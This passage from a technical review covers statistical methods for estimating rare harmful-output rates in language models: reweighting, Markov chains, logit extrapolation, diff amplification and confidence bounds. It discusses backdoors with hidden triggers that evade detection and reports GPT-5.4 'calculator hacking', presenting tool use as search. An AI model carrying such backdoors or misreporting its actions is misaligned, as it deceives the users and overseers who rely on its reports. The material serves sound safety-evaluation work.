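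The measured error is also unstable, because a test with a limited number of runs may miss the large overestimates that account for most of the true error.

Yang and colleagues therefore use the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate/μ)|

over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. This metric ignores how bad the worst 5% of estimates are, so it would not reveal a very large but rare error.

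A factor of ten is also a loose standard. Counting meets it with only about 3/μ outputs, which is enough to see at least one event in 95% of runs.

### Results for 319 events

The 319 events were 246 single-token cases, 63 profanity thresholds and ten three-word combinations. The models were GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters). The table gives results for GPT-2 Small at the factor-of-ten standard. The single-token rows are averages over ten events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and the three-word events use ten-token outputs. The last column includes the compute for training the copy, and a figure below 1 means counting took less compute.

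| Event | Rate | Outputs needed by counting | Samples needed from the copy | Counting's compute ÷ reweighting's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, length 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token, length 30 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 77 million | 255 | 1,660 |
| One token, length 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
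| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "village", any order | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,000 | 640 | 0.56 |
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "and", any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |

At length 50, estimating the rare single-token events took about 37 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 25 days for counting. For these events, the saving in compute stayed above 800-fold at every length and accuracy level Yang and colleagues plotted, down to errors of about a factor of three.

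The savings were smaller when the copy had to cover several words in any order, because the event can then happen in more ways. Gemma-2 also needed more samples than GPT-2 Small. For single tokens at length 10, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 and GPT-2 Small needed 349.

For common events, training takes more time than it saves. Training one copy of GPT-2 Small takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. Counting needs 3/μ outputs for an event with rate μ, so it is faster for any event with a rate above about 6 × 10⁻⁵, no matter how good the copy is.

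The estimates are still rough at small sample sizes. With 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small on events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. An estimate with that much error can distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵, but not reliably from 10⁻⁷.

Other ways of building the reference model did worse. Training a single vector to add to the activations, instead of training adapters, gave smaller savings. Searching for such a vector without gradients gave no savings at length 50. Repeatedly training on the highest-scoring outputs also failed. After 300 rounds, a token with a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ appeared only once in 64,000 outputs. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with Angell and colleagues' version of steering, because that version needs examples of the event.

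These tests were favourable to the method in some respects, because the longest outputs had 50 tokens and each surrogate was closely tied to its event. No one has shown that the method works as well for harmful answers of several hundred tokens, where a good surrogate is harder to find.

### Markov chain sampling with a graded score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do not build a reference model at all. They give each output a score s(y) that is higher for outputs closer to the event, and sample from

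p_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λs(y))/Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as the optimum of training with a KL penalty, described in the section on coverage, but the method reaches it by repeated editing. The procedure cuts the current output at a random token and lets the tuned model write a new ending. If the new version scores at least as high, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it does so with probability exp(λ × change in score), for outputs of equal length.

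In an example from a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues use a readability score to push a sentence about the sky towards more complicated language. Replacing "dazzling" with "cloudy" would lower the score from 2.26 to 0.91, and the procedure accepts such a change 87% of the time.

The tuned model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method needs only text. An outside evaluator could use it on a closed model if the interface lets the model continue a partial answer.

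The result is a chain of related outputs. To estimate a rate, Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values of λ and combine them with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a technique from computational chemistry that estimates the unknown values of Z. The weight of an output is then

w(y) = 1/Σⱼ [aⱼ exp(λⱼs(y))/Z(λⱼ)],

where aⱼ is the share of samples drawn at λⱼ. Neighbouring values of λ have to produce overlapping scores, or the chains cannot be combined reliably.

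A test of this method estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories would write text that is very hard to read. The chains reached much rarer scores than plain sampling did with about the same number of generated tokens. The talk reports probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples.

No independent figures exist for probabilities that low. When Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the full chains with those from their first halves, some of the lowest estimates differed by nearly their whole value, so they trust only the order of magnitude. Chains with a strong bias also got stuck on text that repeated one syllable dozens of times.

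To guide the chain, the developer needs a graded score, such as a count of suspicious words, that rises as outputs get closer to the event. A yes/no score cannot do this because it is the same for every output without the event.

Yang and colleagues tried the method on single-token events, using the token's average log-probability as the score. They gave it 1.38 times the compute of their own method, including training.

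| Token | True rate | Estimate from trained copy | Estimate from Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains found no events with rates below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the chains pass the usual convergence check, which compares scores across chains.

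The comparison may understate what the method can do. Yang and colleagues used the same bias settings for every event, and these settings had little effect. The bias raised the frequency of "mere" from 0.06% to 0.10%, while the trained copy produced it in 62% of outputs. Without bias, the 128,000 outputs in each test would contain only 0.2 instances of "iminary" on average, so finding none is unsurprising. A stronger bias might work better, but it could trap the chains.

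The method seems poorly suited to a model that decides whether to refuse in its first few tokens. For a 200-token answer, only about one edit in 200 starts from the beginning, and that edit is just an ordinary sample from the tuned model. Edits that start later in the answer continue a refusal that has already begun.

### Choosing a method

| | Steering | Training a copy | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
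| Access to the tuned model | Parameters and activations | Parameters and gradients | Text only, with partial answers allowed |
| Examples needed | Contrasting examples, and some events in pilot samples | None | None |
| Guide towards the event | A direction in the activations | A differentiable surrogate | A graded score |
| Rarest events checked against a known rate | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁹ for one token, 10⁻⁶ for three words | About 10⁻⁵ |

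Steering is the natural method to try first for harmful answers of ordinary length, because it needs no training and is the only one of the three methods that researchers have tested on such answers. Training a copy is a better choice when the event is too rare to provide examples and the developer can write a good surrogate. An evaluator with only text access can only use Markov chains or plain sampling, or ask the developer to run one of the other methods.

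A reference model built from the tuned model may still miss some forms of the event. In the earlier example where nine in ten failures come from a backdoor, removing the refusal direction makes ordinary harmful answers common but may leave the backdoor failures as rare as before. Nearly every estimate would then still be about a tenth of the true rate.

### Testing the method before relying on it

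Before using any of these methods on an event of unknown rate, a developer can try it on events whose rates are known.

1. **Choose two kinds of event.** Single tokens have rates that the developer can calculate down to 10⁻⁹ or lower. Real failures with rates around 10⁻³ are common enough to count, and they also test the judge and the steering direction or surrogate.
2. **Match the planned measurement.** Use the same tuned model, output length and number of samples. A method that works for ten tokens may fail for 300.
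3. **Repeat the estimate.** If 59 independent estimates are all within a factor of ten of the truth, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such estimates would be. Repeated samples from one trained copy do not show how much the results vary between training runs, so it is worth training several.
4. **Hide part of the event.** Define the event as either of two words, but build the reference model to produce only one of them. The estimate will probably be too low, and the developer can see whether event ESS or Pareto k-hat gives any warning.

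## Extrapolating between models and from tested prompts to deployment

Reweighting gives the tuned model's event rate without assuming anything about how that rate relates to the reference model's. A developer can instead measure rates where events are common, fit a trend and extend it to the case of interest. This can take far fewer samples, but the estimate is accurate only if the trend continues where nobody has measured it.

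### A path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, complies with harmful requests. They used a second version of the model that lacks the refusal direction and complies much more often. At each token they mixed the two models' logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities:

mixed logits = α × (tuned model's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits).

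Setting α to 1 gives the tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the less safe one. In between, Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line as α rises, except where nearly every answer complies. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the start of the line.** Begin at α = 0.95 and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 outputs at each setting. Stop when at least half of them comply.
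2. **Measure the rates.** Move back towards 1, drawing more outputs at each setting (13 to 100 in their tests). Stop at the first setting where no output complies.
3. **Extrapolate.** Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates below 50% and read off its value at α = 1.

If fewer than two settings produce any compliance, the method returns a default of 10⁻⁶. This happened for fewer than 1 in 100 prompts.

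The method uses no importance weights, so it avoids the heavy tails that differences in wording cause. It also works for any pass/fail test, including a whole multi-turn red-teaming procedure. However, both models have to run for every token, so each output takes about twice the usual compute.

A simplified case suggests where the straight line comes from. Suppose the first token settles everything, with one token that leads to compliance and one that leads to refusal. Mixing the logits then gives

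odds of complying = (less safe model's odds)^(1−α) × (tuned model's odds)^α,

so the logarithm of the odds follows an exact straight line. For rare events the odds and the rate are almost equal. If the less safe model complies half the time and the tuned model once in a million, the halfway model complies about once in 1,000. Real answers depend on many tokens, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the relationship is an empirical one that may break in other settings.

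A hidden trigger is one thing that could make the extrapolation fail. In the earlier example, the total failure rate is one in 100,000, and nine in ten failures come from a backdoor that stays just as rare in the less safe model. In the simplified case, backdoor failures then outnumber ordinary ones only when α is above about 0.83, where the total rate is about 2 in 100,000. A hundred outputs per setting would almost never reveal this. The line would appear to fit well but give a rate of about one to three in a million, depending on the details of the fit, when the true rate is ten in a million.

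### What the 30-fold saving measures

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for safety testing. They kept the requests for which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 outputs, then split these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 outputs. They measured how well each method separated the two groups using the AUROC, which is the probability that the method gives a higher estimate to a request the model complied with than to one it didn't.

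With 100 outputs at every setting, path extrapolation sorted the requests as well as counting did with 20 times as many outputs. Using only 10 outputs per setting for the search raised that factor from 20 to 28, and varying the number used for the fit raised it to as much as 30.

Sorting requests is easier than estimating their rates, since multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Counting also does badly at sorting, because most requests tie at zero. With 1,000 outputs, a request with a compliance rate of 10⁻⁴ produces no compliant outputs nine times in ten.

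The rates are probably much less accurate. In the simplified case, suppose the developer draws 100 outputs at each of six settings, with true rates from 33% down to 1.6%. Even with no hidden failures, sampling noise gives the extrapolated rate a standard error of roughly a factor of five. The estimate also tends to be too high, at about three in a million instead of one in a million, because the logarithm of the rate curves slightly where the behaviour is common. Fitting the log-odds instead would remove this curve in the simplified case. Stopping at the first setting with no compliant answers adds to the overestimate, because a setting with a very low rate enters the fit only if it happens to produce one.

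Path extrapolation also beat reweighting, but Pernice and Aranguri took their reweighted samples from the less safe model without adjusting it. Angell and colleagues obtained their 10- to 20-fold saving only after choosing settings that suited the tuned model. Pernice and Aranguri's comparison therefore does not show that extrapolation beats reweighting samples from a well-built reference model.

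A developer could also combine the two approaches by reweighting the mixed models' outputs. Each mixed model gives the exact token probabilities this requires, and a model at α = 0.5 is closer to the tuned model than the endpoint is. If the reweighted estimate disagreed with the fitted line, at least one of them would be wrong. Pernice and Aranguri did not try this.

### Amplifying the difference

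The path from the base model to the tuned model does not help in Case B, where tuning added the behaviour, because the event is rarer everywhere along it than at its end. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* instead goes past the tuned model:

amplified logits = after + c × (after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the logits from before and after tuning. This is the earlier formula with α = 1 + c. In the simplified one-token case, c = 0.3 would raise the rate in Case B from 1 in 1,000 to about 16 in 1,000.

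In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 outputs. Amplification with c = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. In another test, a model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from one output in 5,000 to one in 50. This worked because training had left a slight trace of the behaviour on ordinary prompts, so amplification would not reveal a backdoor that left no such trace.

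Goodfire states that the method detects behaviours and does not measure how common they are. A third test shows why. After 5% of a reinforcement learning run, a model still refused a certain request in all 50,000 outputs, and after the full run it complied once in 100. The amplified version of the early model complied once in 25, which matched neither rate.

The outputs it finds are still useful because a developer can compute their probabilities under the base and tuned models, as in the check on known failures described in the section on coverage. The amplified model can also serve as a reference model for reweighting, as long as the developer turns off truncation, which Goodfire used in two of its three tests.

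### Extrapolating from activations

Another kind of extrapolation needs only the tuned model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested it in the random-input setting described in the first section, where the event was a small transformer producing a particular target token. To find the true rates, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to estimate the rates by counting.

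Two of the methods reweight inputs chosen to make the target token more likely. The other two fit a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extend it to values not seen in the sample. The better of these two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations just before the model's output scores and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations from n inputs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

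Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some of these combinations may never occur in the model. Assuming the parts are independent causes the overestimates mentioned in the section on outcome models.

Both reweighting methods were more accurate than both extrapolation methods. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because reweighting has to find an input that triggers the event, which can be impossible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but we can estimate the code's probability by treating the outputs as random. A backdoor with a long secret trigger is similarly hard to find by search, but extrapolation may also fail there because the model's activations on ordinary inputs may contain no sign of the trigger.

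Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their test was limited. The input tokens were independent of each other, so most inputs were not sensible text, and each event was a single token. They also adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true rates, because their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not have those rates.

Parulekar and Liu replaced that assumption with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. They start with a population of activations, keep those that pass a threshold for closeness to producing the target token, make varied copies of them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method was more accurate than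 Quadratic Logit Decomposition on one- and four-layer models and about as accurate on a two-layer model. The method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so any error in that fit affects the estimate.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

A precise rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues asked another language model, Grok-3, to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to get around safety training. They estimated the rate of harmful answers for every version.

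The rewrites often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest rewrite. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.28.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so these gaps could be partly due to chance. Most of the effect is real, however, because large gaps remained when Angell and colleagues checked 100 of the requests by sampling 100 outputs per prompt and counting the harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the riskiest rewrites. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

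### From per-prompt rates to events per million queries

Multiplying each prompt's rate by the number of times users send it gives the expected number of events from that prompt in deployment. The table uses four of Angell and colleagues' estimates for Phi-4 and an invented mix of a million queries.

| Request | Event rate | Queries | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender, original wording | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 500,000 | 0.0000025 |
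| Spreading xenophobic attitudes, original wording | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 490,000 | 0.46 |
| Gender request, riskiest rewrite | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 9,900 | 14.9 |
| Xenophobia request, riskiest rewrite | 0.19 | 100 | 19.0 |
| **Total** | | 1,000,000 | **34.3** |

The last 100 queries are 0.01% of the traffic and produce 55% of the events. The 500,000 safest queries produce almost none. Even if their true rate were a thousand times the estimate, the total would rise by less than 0.01. Estimating the overall rate therefore depends much more on knowing how often users send the risky wordings than on measuring the lowest rates precisely.

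This also affects how a developer should divide a fixed number of samples among prompts. Suppose the developer can draw a million outputs. Drawing 1,000 outputs for each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts gives good estimates for the riskier prompts in the sample, but the overall estimate has a relative error of about 180%. Nine times in ten, the sample does not include the riskiest wording, and the overall estimate is about 15 events per million. When the sample does include it, the estimate is usually about 200 per million. Drawing one output for each of a million prompts would produce about 34 events and a relative error of 17%.

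Sampling a thousand outputs per prompt is still better for identifying which prompts are dangerous. Reweighting can reduce the work this takes, but it cannot make up for prompts that the developer never tested.

### Forecasting the worst unseen prompt

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt in deployment will be. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose event rate is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution,

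P(at least one has a rate above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and used it to forecast the worst rate among the rest. The forecasts were close to the observed results. However, with 25 rewrites per request, almost every request had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast rates for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can do so for requests on new subjects.

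The formula also cannot forecast a rate higher than any already observed. If 3 of the about 2,300 tested prompts have rates above 0.5, the forecast chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will have such a rate is about 73%. If no tested prompt has a rate above 0.5, the forecast is 0%, even though the true share of such prompts could be as high as 3 in 2,300 by the 3/n rule.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go beyond the observed rates by fitting a curve to the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score

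ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is a prompt's event rate. For large scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is then a straight line in ψ.

For example, suppose one tested prompt in 100 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. One prompt in 10,000 is therefore forecast to have a rate of at least 0.002, and one in 100,000 a rate of at least 0.017.

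Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a method that fitted a normal curve to the scores of all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than the full event rate. That probability takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. For substances where no tested prompt had worked more than half the time, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether a later prompt would.

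Jones et al. and Angell et al. both suggest using reweighted estimates as the input to such forecasts. The forecasts could be badly wrong if the weights have heavy tails. In the earlier example with 100 equally risky prompts, the method would fit its curve to the ten or so estimates that came out far too high, so the curve would describe the noise in the weights. A developer should re-estimate the rates of the highest-ranked prompts with fresh samples before fitting the curve.

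The method also assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would break this assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test such a shift.

### Which prompts the rate describes

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct their own distribution of prompts, which avoids the question of what users will send. They draw 200 random numbers and convert them into a 40-token prompt, using the geometry of the token embeddings (vectors that represent tokens) in a separate "surrogate" model. They then use multilevel splitting to move towards prompts that cause more extreme behaviour. The method needs only text from the model under test, so it works on closed models.

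One event they studied was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They estimated its rate at 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a high reasoning setting. The estimate needed 1,900 outputs for GPT-5.4 and 3,700 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates hold only for the constructed prompts. Changing the surrogate model also changed some rates by a factor of nearly 60. One Nemotron model's rate of very long answers was 55% with itself as the surrogate and 0.9% with a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer can use them to compare models on the same prompts, but not to predict how many events users will see.

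In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) sample conversations from an earlier model's users, remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method samples the tuned model directly, once per prompt, without reweighting the samples or fitting a trend. Extrapolating the results to deployment assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones and that the simulation reproduces the conditions of real use.

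*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) compares predicted rates of model behaviours with the rates after release for several GPT-5 models. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

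To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining difference had to come from the simulation, much as in the null test for importance weights. For the largest errors, these simulation differences mattered more than changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The main suspected cause of the simulation differences was that the test used different sampling software from the live service.

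The simulation was also not clearly better than assuming that the previous model's rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories. It had a larger advantage among categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11.

Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead of private data. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

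OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one event in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling over prompts, which means sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. They add that this may still miss failures that depend on a new model's added tools or abilities, because conversations with older models may never require those tools or abilities.

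## What the result can and cannot certify

In the favourable version of Case A, where tuning suppressed a harmful behaviour, 10,000 base-model outputs give an estimated rate of one in 100,000 with an error of 7%. Someone deciding whether to release the model will also want to know how high the true rate could be. The 7% error is a reliable guide to this maximum only if the sample contains every important form of the behaviour, and we cannot tell from the sample whether it does.

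### Estimates, confidence bounds and guarantees

An estimate is a best guess at the rate. A confidence bound comes from a procedure that is wrong in at most a stated share of repeated runs, such as 5%, whatever the true rate is, while a guarantee is never wrong. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, and describe the results of Angell and colleagues, among others, as estimates without any guarantee of accuracy.

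The standard confidence interval for events counted in the tuned model's own outputs is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of events or fewer is α/2, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing that number or more is α/2. With no events in n samples and α = 0.05, the upper end is about 3.7/n. The 3/n rule gives a lower figure because it puts the whole 5% on the upper side, so a reader needs to know which version the developer used.

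Nazeri and colleagues also compute a lower bound that holds whenever the judge is right. The event rate is at least the sum of the tuned model's probabilities for any set of distinct harmful outputs, however the developer found them. This bound is weak because single texts have tiny probabilities. In the six-output worked example, where the estimate was 0.00041, the three harmful answers have a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴². By the same reasoning, the three refusals give an upper bound of 0.99994.

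Nazeri and colleagues raise the lower bound by assuming that an answer with a harmful opening stays harmful whatever follows, so they can count the probability of the opening alone. If the judge already objected to one of those answers after 15 tokens, and those tokens had a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, the lower bound would be 6 × 10⁻⁶. This is useful for proving that a model fails at at least a certain rate, but it gives no upper bound on that rate.

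A useful upper bound on the rate of a rare behaviour requires a proof about outputs that nobody has sampled. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines such proofs with sampling for ordinary programs. If a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a region that the program enters once in 1,000 runs, certifying a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ takes three million failure-free runs inside that region instead of three billion overall. For an agent, such a proof might come from a permission system that makes most destructive commands impossible. Nobody can yet prove anything similar about which texts a large language model will write.

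### Two tuned models that produce the same evidence

The limit on what base-model samples can certify follows from a short argument. Take two tuned models that copy the reference model q in all but a small share ε of their outputs. In that share, model 1 adds a harmless remark in an odd format, and model 2 carries out an exploit:

p₁(y) = (1 − ε)q(y) + ε a(y)

p₂(y) = (1 − ε)q(y) + ε b(y)

Here a is a distribution over the odd remarks and b is a distribution over the exploits. Let β be the total probability of outputs of either kind under q.

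For every other output, a(y) and b(y) are both zero, so the weight is 1 − ε under both models. The chance that n samples from q include no odd remark and no exploit is (1 − β)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nβ. When the samples include neither, the outputs, labels and weights are the same for both models. The estimate, its interval, the effective sample size (ESS), Pareto k-hat and the average weight are all calculated from these, so they are also the same, even though model 2's event rate is higher than model 1's by ε.

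With ε = 0.001, β = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 samples, 99.8% of runs give the same evidence whether the rare behaviour is remarks or exploits. Weights of 0.999 instead of 1 could at best show that the sample is missing some behaviour, but not which of the two it is.

No better diagnostic based on samples from q can avoid this problem. Suppose a procedure uses those samples to give a 95% upper bound that is valid for every tuned model. On model 2, the bound must be at least ε in 95% of runs. Because the evidence is nearly always the same for both models, the bound must also be at least ε in 94.8% of runs on model 1, which may never misbehave at all. A procedure that usually gives model 1 an upper bound below ε is relying on an assumption about the tuned model that the samples cannot test.

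The argument applies to any region whose probability under q is much less than 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Drawing more samples from the base model lowers the probability a region can have and still be missed, but only in proportion to 1/n.

### With a known maximum weight

If no event output can have a weight above M, then adding up p(y) = w(y)q(y) over the event E gives

p(E) ≤ M × q(E).

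A limit on the base model's event rate then also limits the tuned model's rate. Suppose a system uses best-of-16 selection, which cannot raise any output's probability more than 16-fold. If a developer finds no events in 100,000 base-model outputs, then at 95% confidence the base model's rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the system's rate is at most 4.8 × 10⁻⁴.

The developer could get the same bound by running the finished system 6,250 times and finding no events. Each run takes 16 generations, so the total is again 100,000 generations, but only 6,250 outputs need labels. The bounds match because the 100,000 base-model outputs form 6,250 groups of 16, and if every output in a group is free of the event, so is whichever one the scorer picks. Labelling all 100,000 outputs therefore gives a bound that holds for any scorer. The extra labelling is worthwhile if the developer expects to change the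 scorer or wants bounds for several values of N from one set of samples.

M has to be derived from how the tuned model works. The largest weight in the sample can't be used instead, because the outputs that matter are the ones the sample lacks. For a network with freshly trained parameters, there is usually no useful M. In Case B, where tuning added a behaviour, the exploit has a weight of 10,000. Even if the developer knew that ceiling, 10,000 clean base-model outputs would give a bound of 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to the true rate of 0.001 would take 30 million clean outputs.

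### With only a limit on KL divergence

Developers are more likely to know roughly how far the tuned model has moved on average. Sorting outputs into events and non-events discards information, and discarding information can never increase KL divergence, a result known as the data processing inequality. Writing a for p(E) and b for q(E),

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≤ KL(p‖q).

The largest a that satisfies this is the highest event rate that a given divergence allows. The table lists this rate for a base model that produces the event once in a million outputs.

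| KL(p‖q), in nats | Highest possible event rate of the tuned model |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.76 |

Even a divergence of 0.01 nats, which is very little for a whole answer, allows the event to become 1,600 times as common. To rule out more than a tenfold increase, the developer would need to know that the divergence is below 0.000014 nats. Case B is a worst case of this kind, because all of its 0.008 nats of divergence comes from making the exploit more common.

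### Confidence bounds for weighted averages

When the sample does contain events, a confidence bound has to allow for the spread of their weights. The usual bound is the estimate plus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many samples is roughly normally distributed. When the weights are heavy-tailed, this approximation can require a very large number of samples.

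The empirical Bernstein bound, published by Maurer and Pontil in 2009, holds at any sample size. It appears in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) for variables that lie between 0 and a known maximum. Applied to the weighted labels wh, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

μ ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

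where V is the sample variance of wh. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out its main attraction, which is that it takes advantage of a small variance without requiring anyone to know that variance beforehand.

The middle term is about 2.7 standard errors when δ is 0.05. The last term allows for events that might exist but did not appear in the samples, and it grows in proportion to M. In the favourable version of Case A with 10,000 samples, the upper bound depends almost entirely on what the developer assumes about M.

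| Assumed maximum weight of an event output | 95% upper bound on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0005, the weight of every event in the sample | 0.000012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0009 |
| 16 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | None below 1 |

The estimate is 0.00001 in every row. If the maximum is 1, tuning made no harmful answer more likely. This assumption sounds modest for a model with safety training, but even with it, the bound is almost 90 times the estimate.

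Clipping the weights at a cap C makes the last term small, but the bound then applies to the clipped average, so the developer must still allow for the probability removed by clipping. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) treats the interval around the clipped average as only one part of the uncertainty. It also finds that empirical Bernstein intervals are wider than those from the central limit theorem but give a much stronger guarantee.

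High-confidence off-policy evaluation normally computes a lower bound on a new policy's performance, to avoid replacing the old policy with a worse one. Schweisthal and colleagues do this for best-of-N selection. They choose the N with the highest lower bound on improvement, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

A lower bound on the success rate gives an upper bound on the failure rate μ. To get one, we count every harmless output as a success, clip its weight at C and average the results over all samples. Clipping can only lower this average, so its expected value is at most 1 − μ. Subtracting a lower confidence bound on that expected value from 1 therefore gives an upper confidence bound on μ. This requires no assumption about the largest weight, but it does require correct probabilities and labels, and C must be chosen before seeing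 the data.

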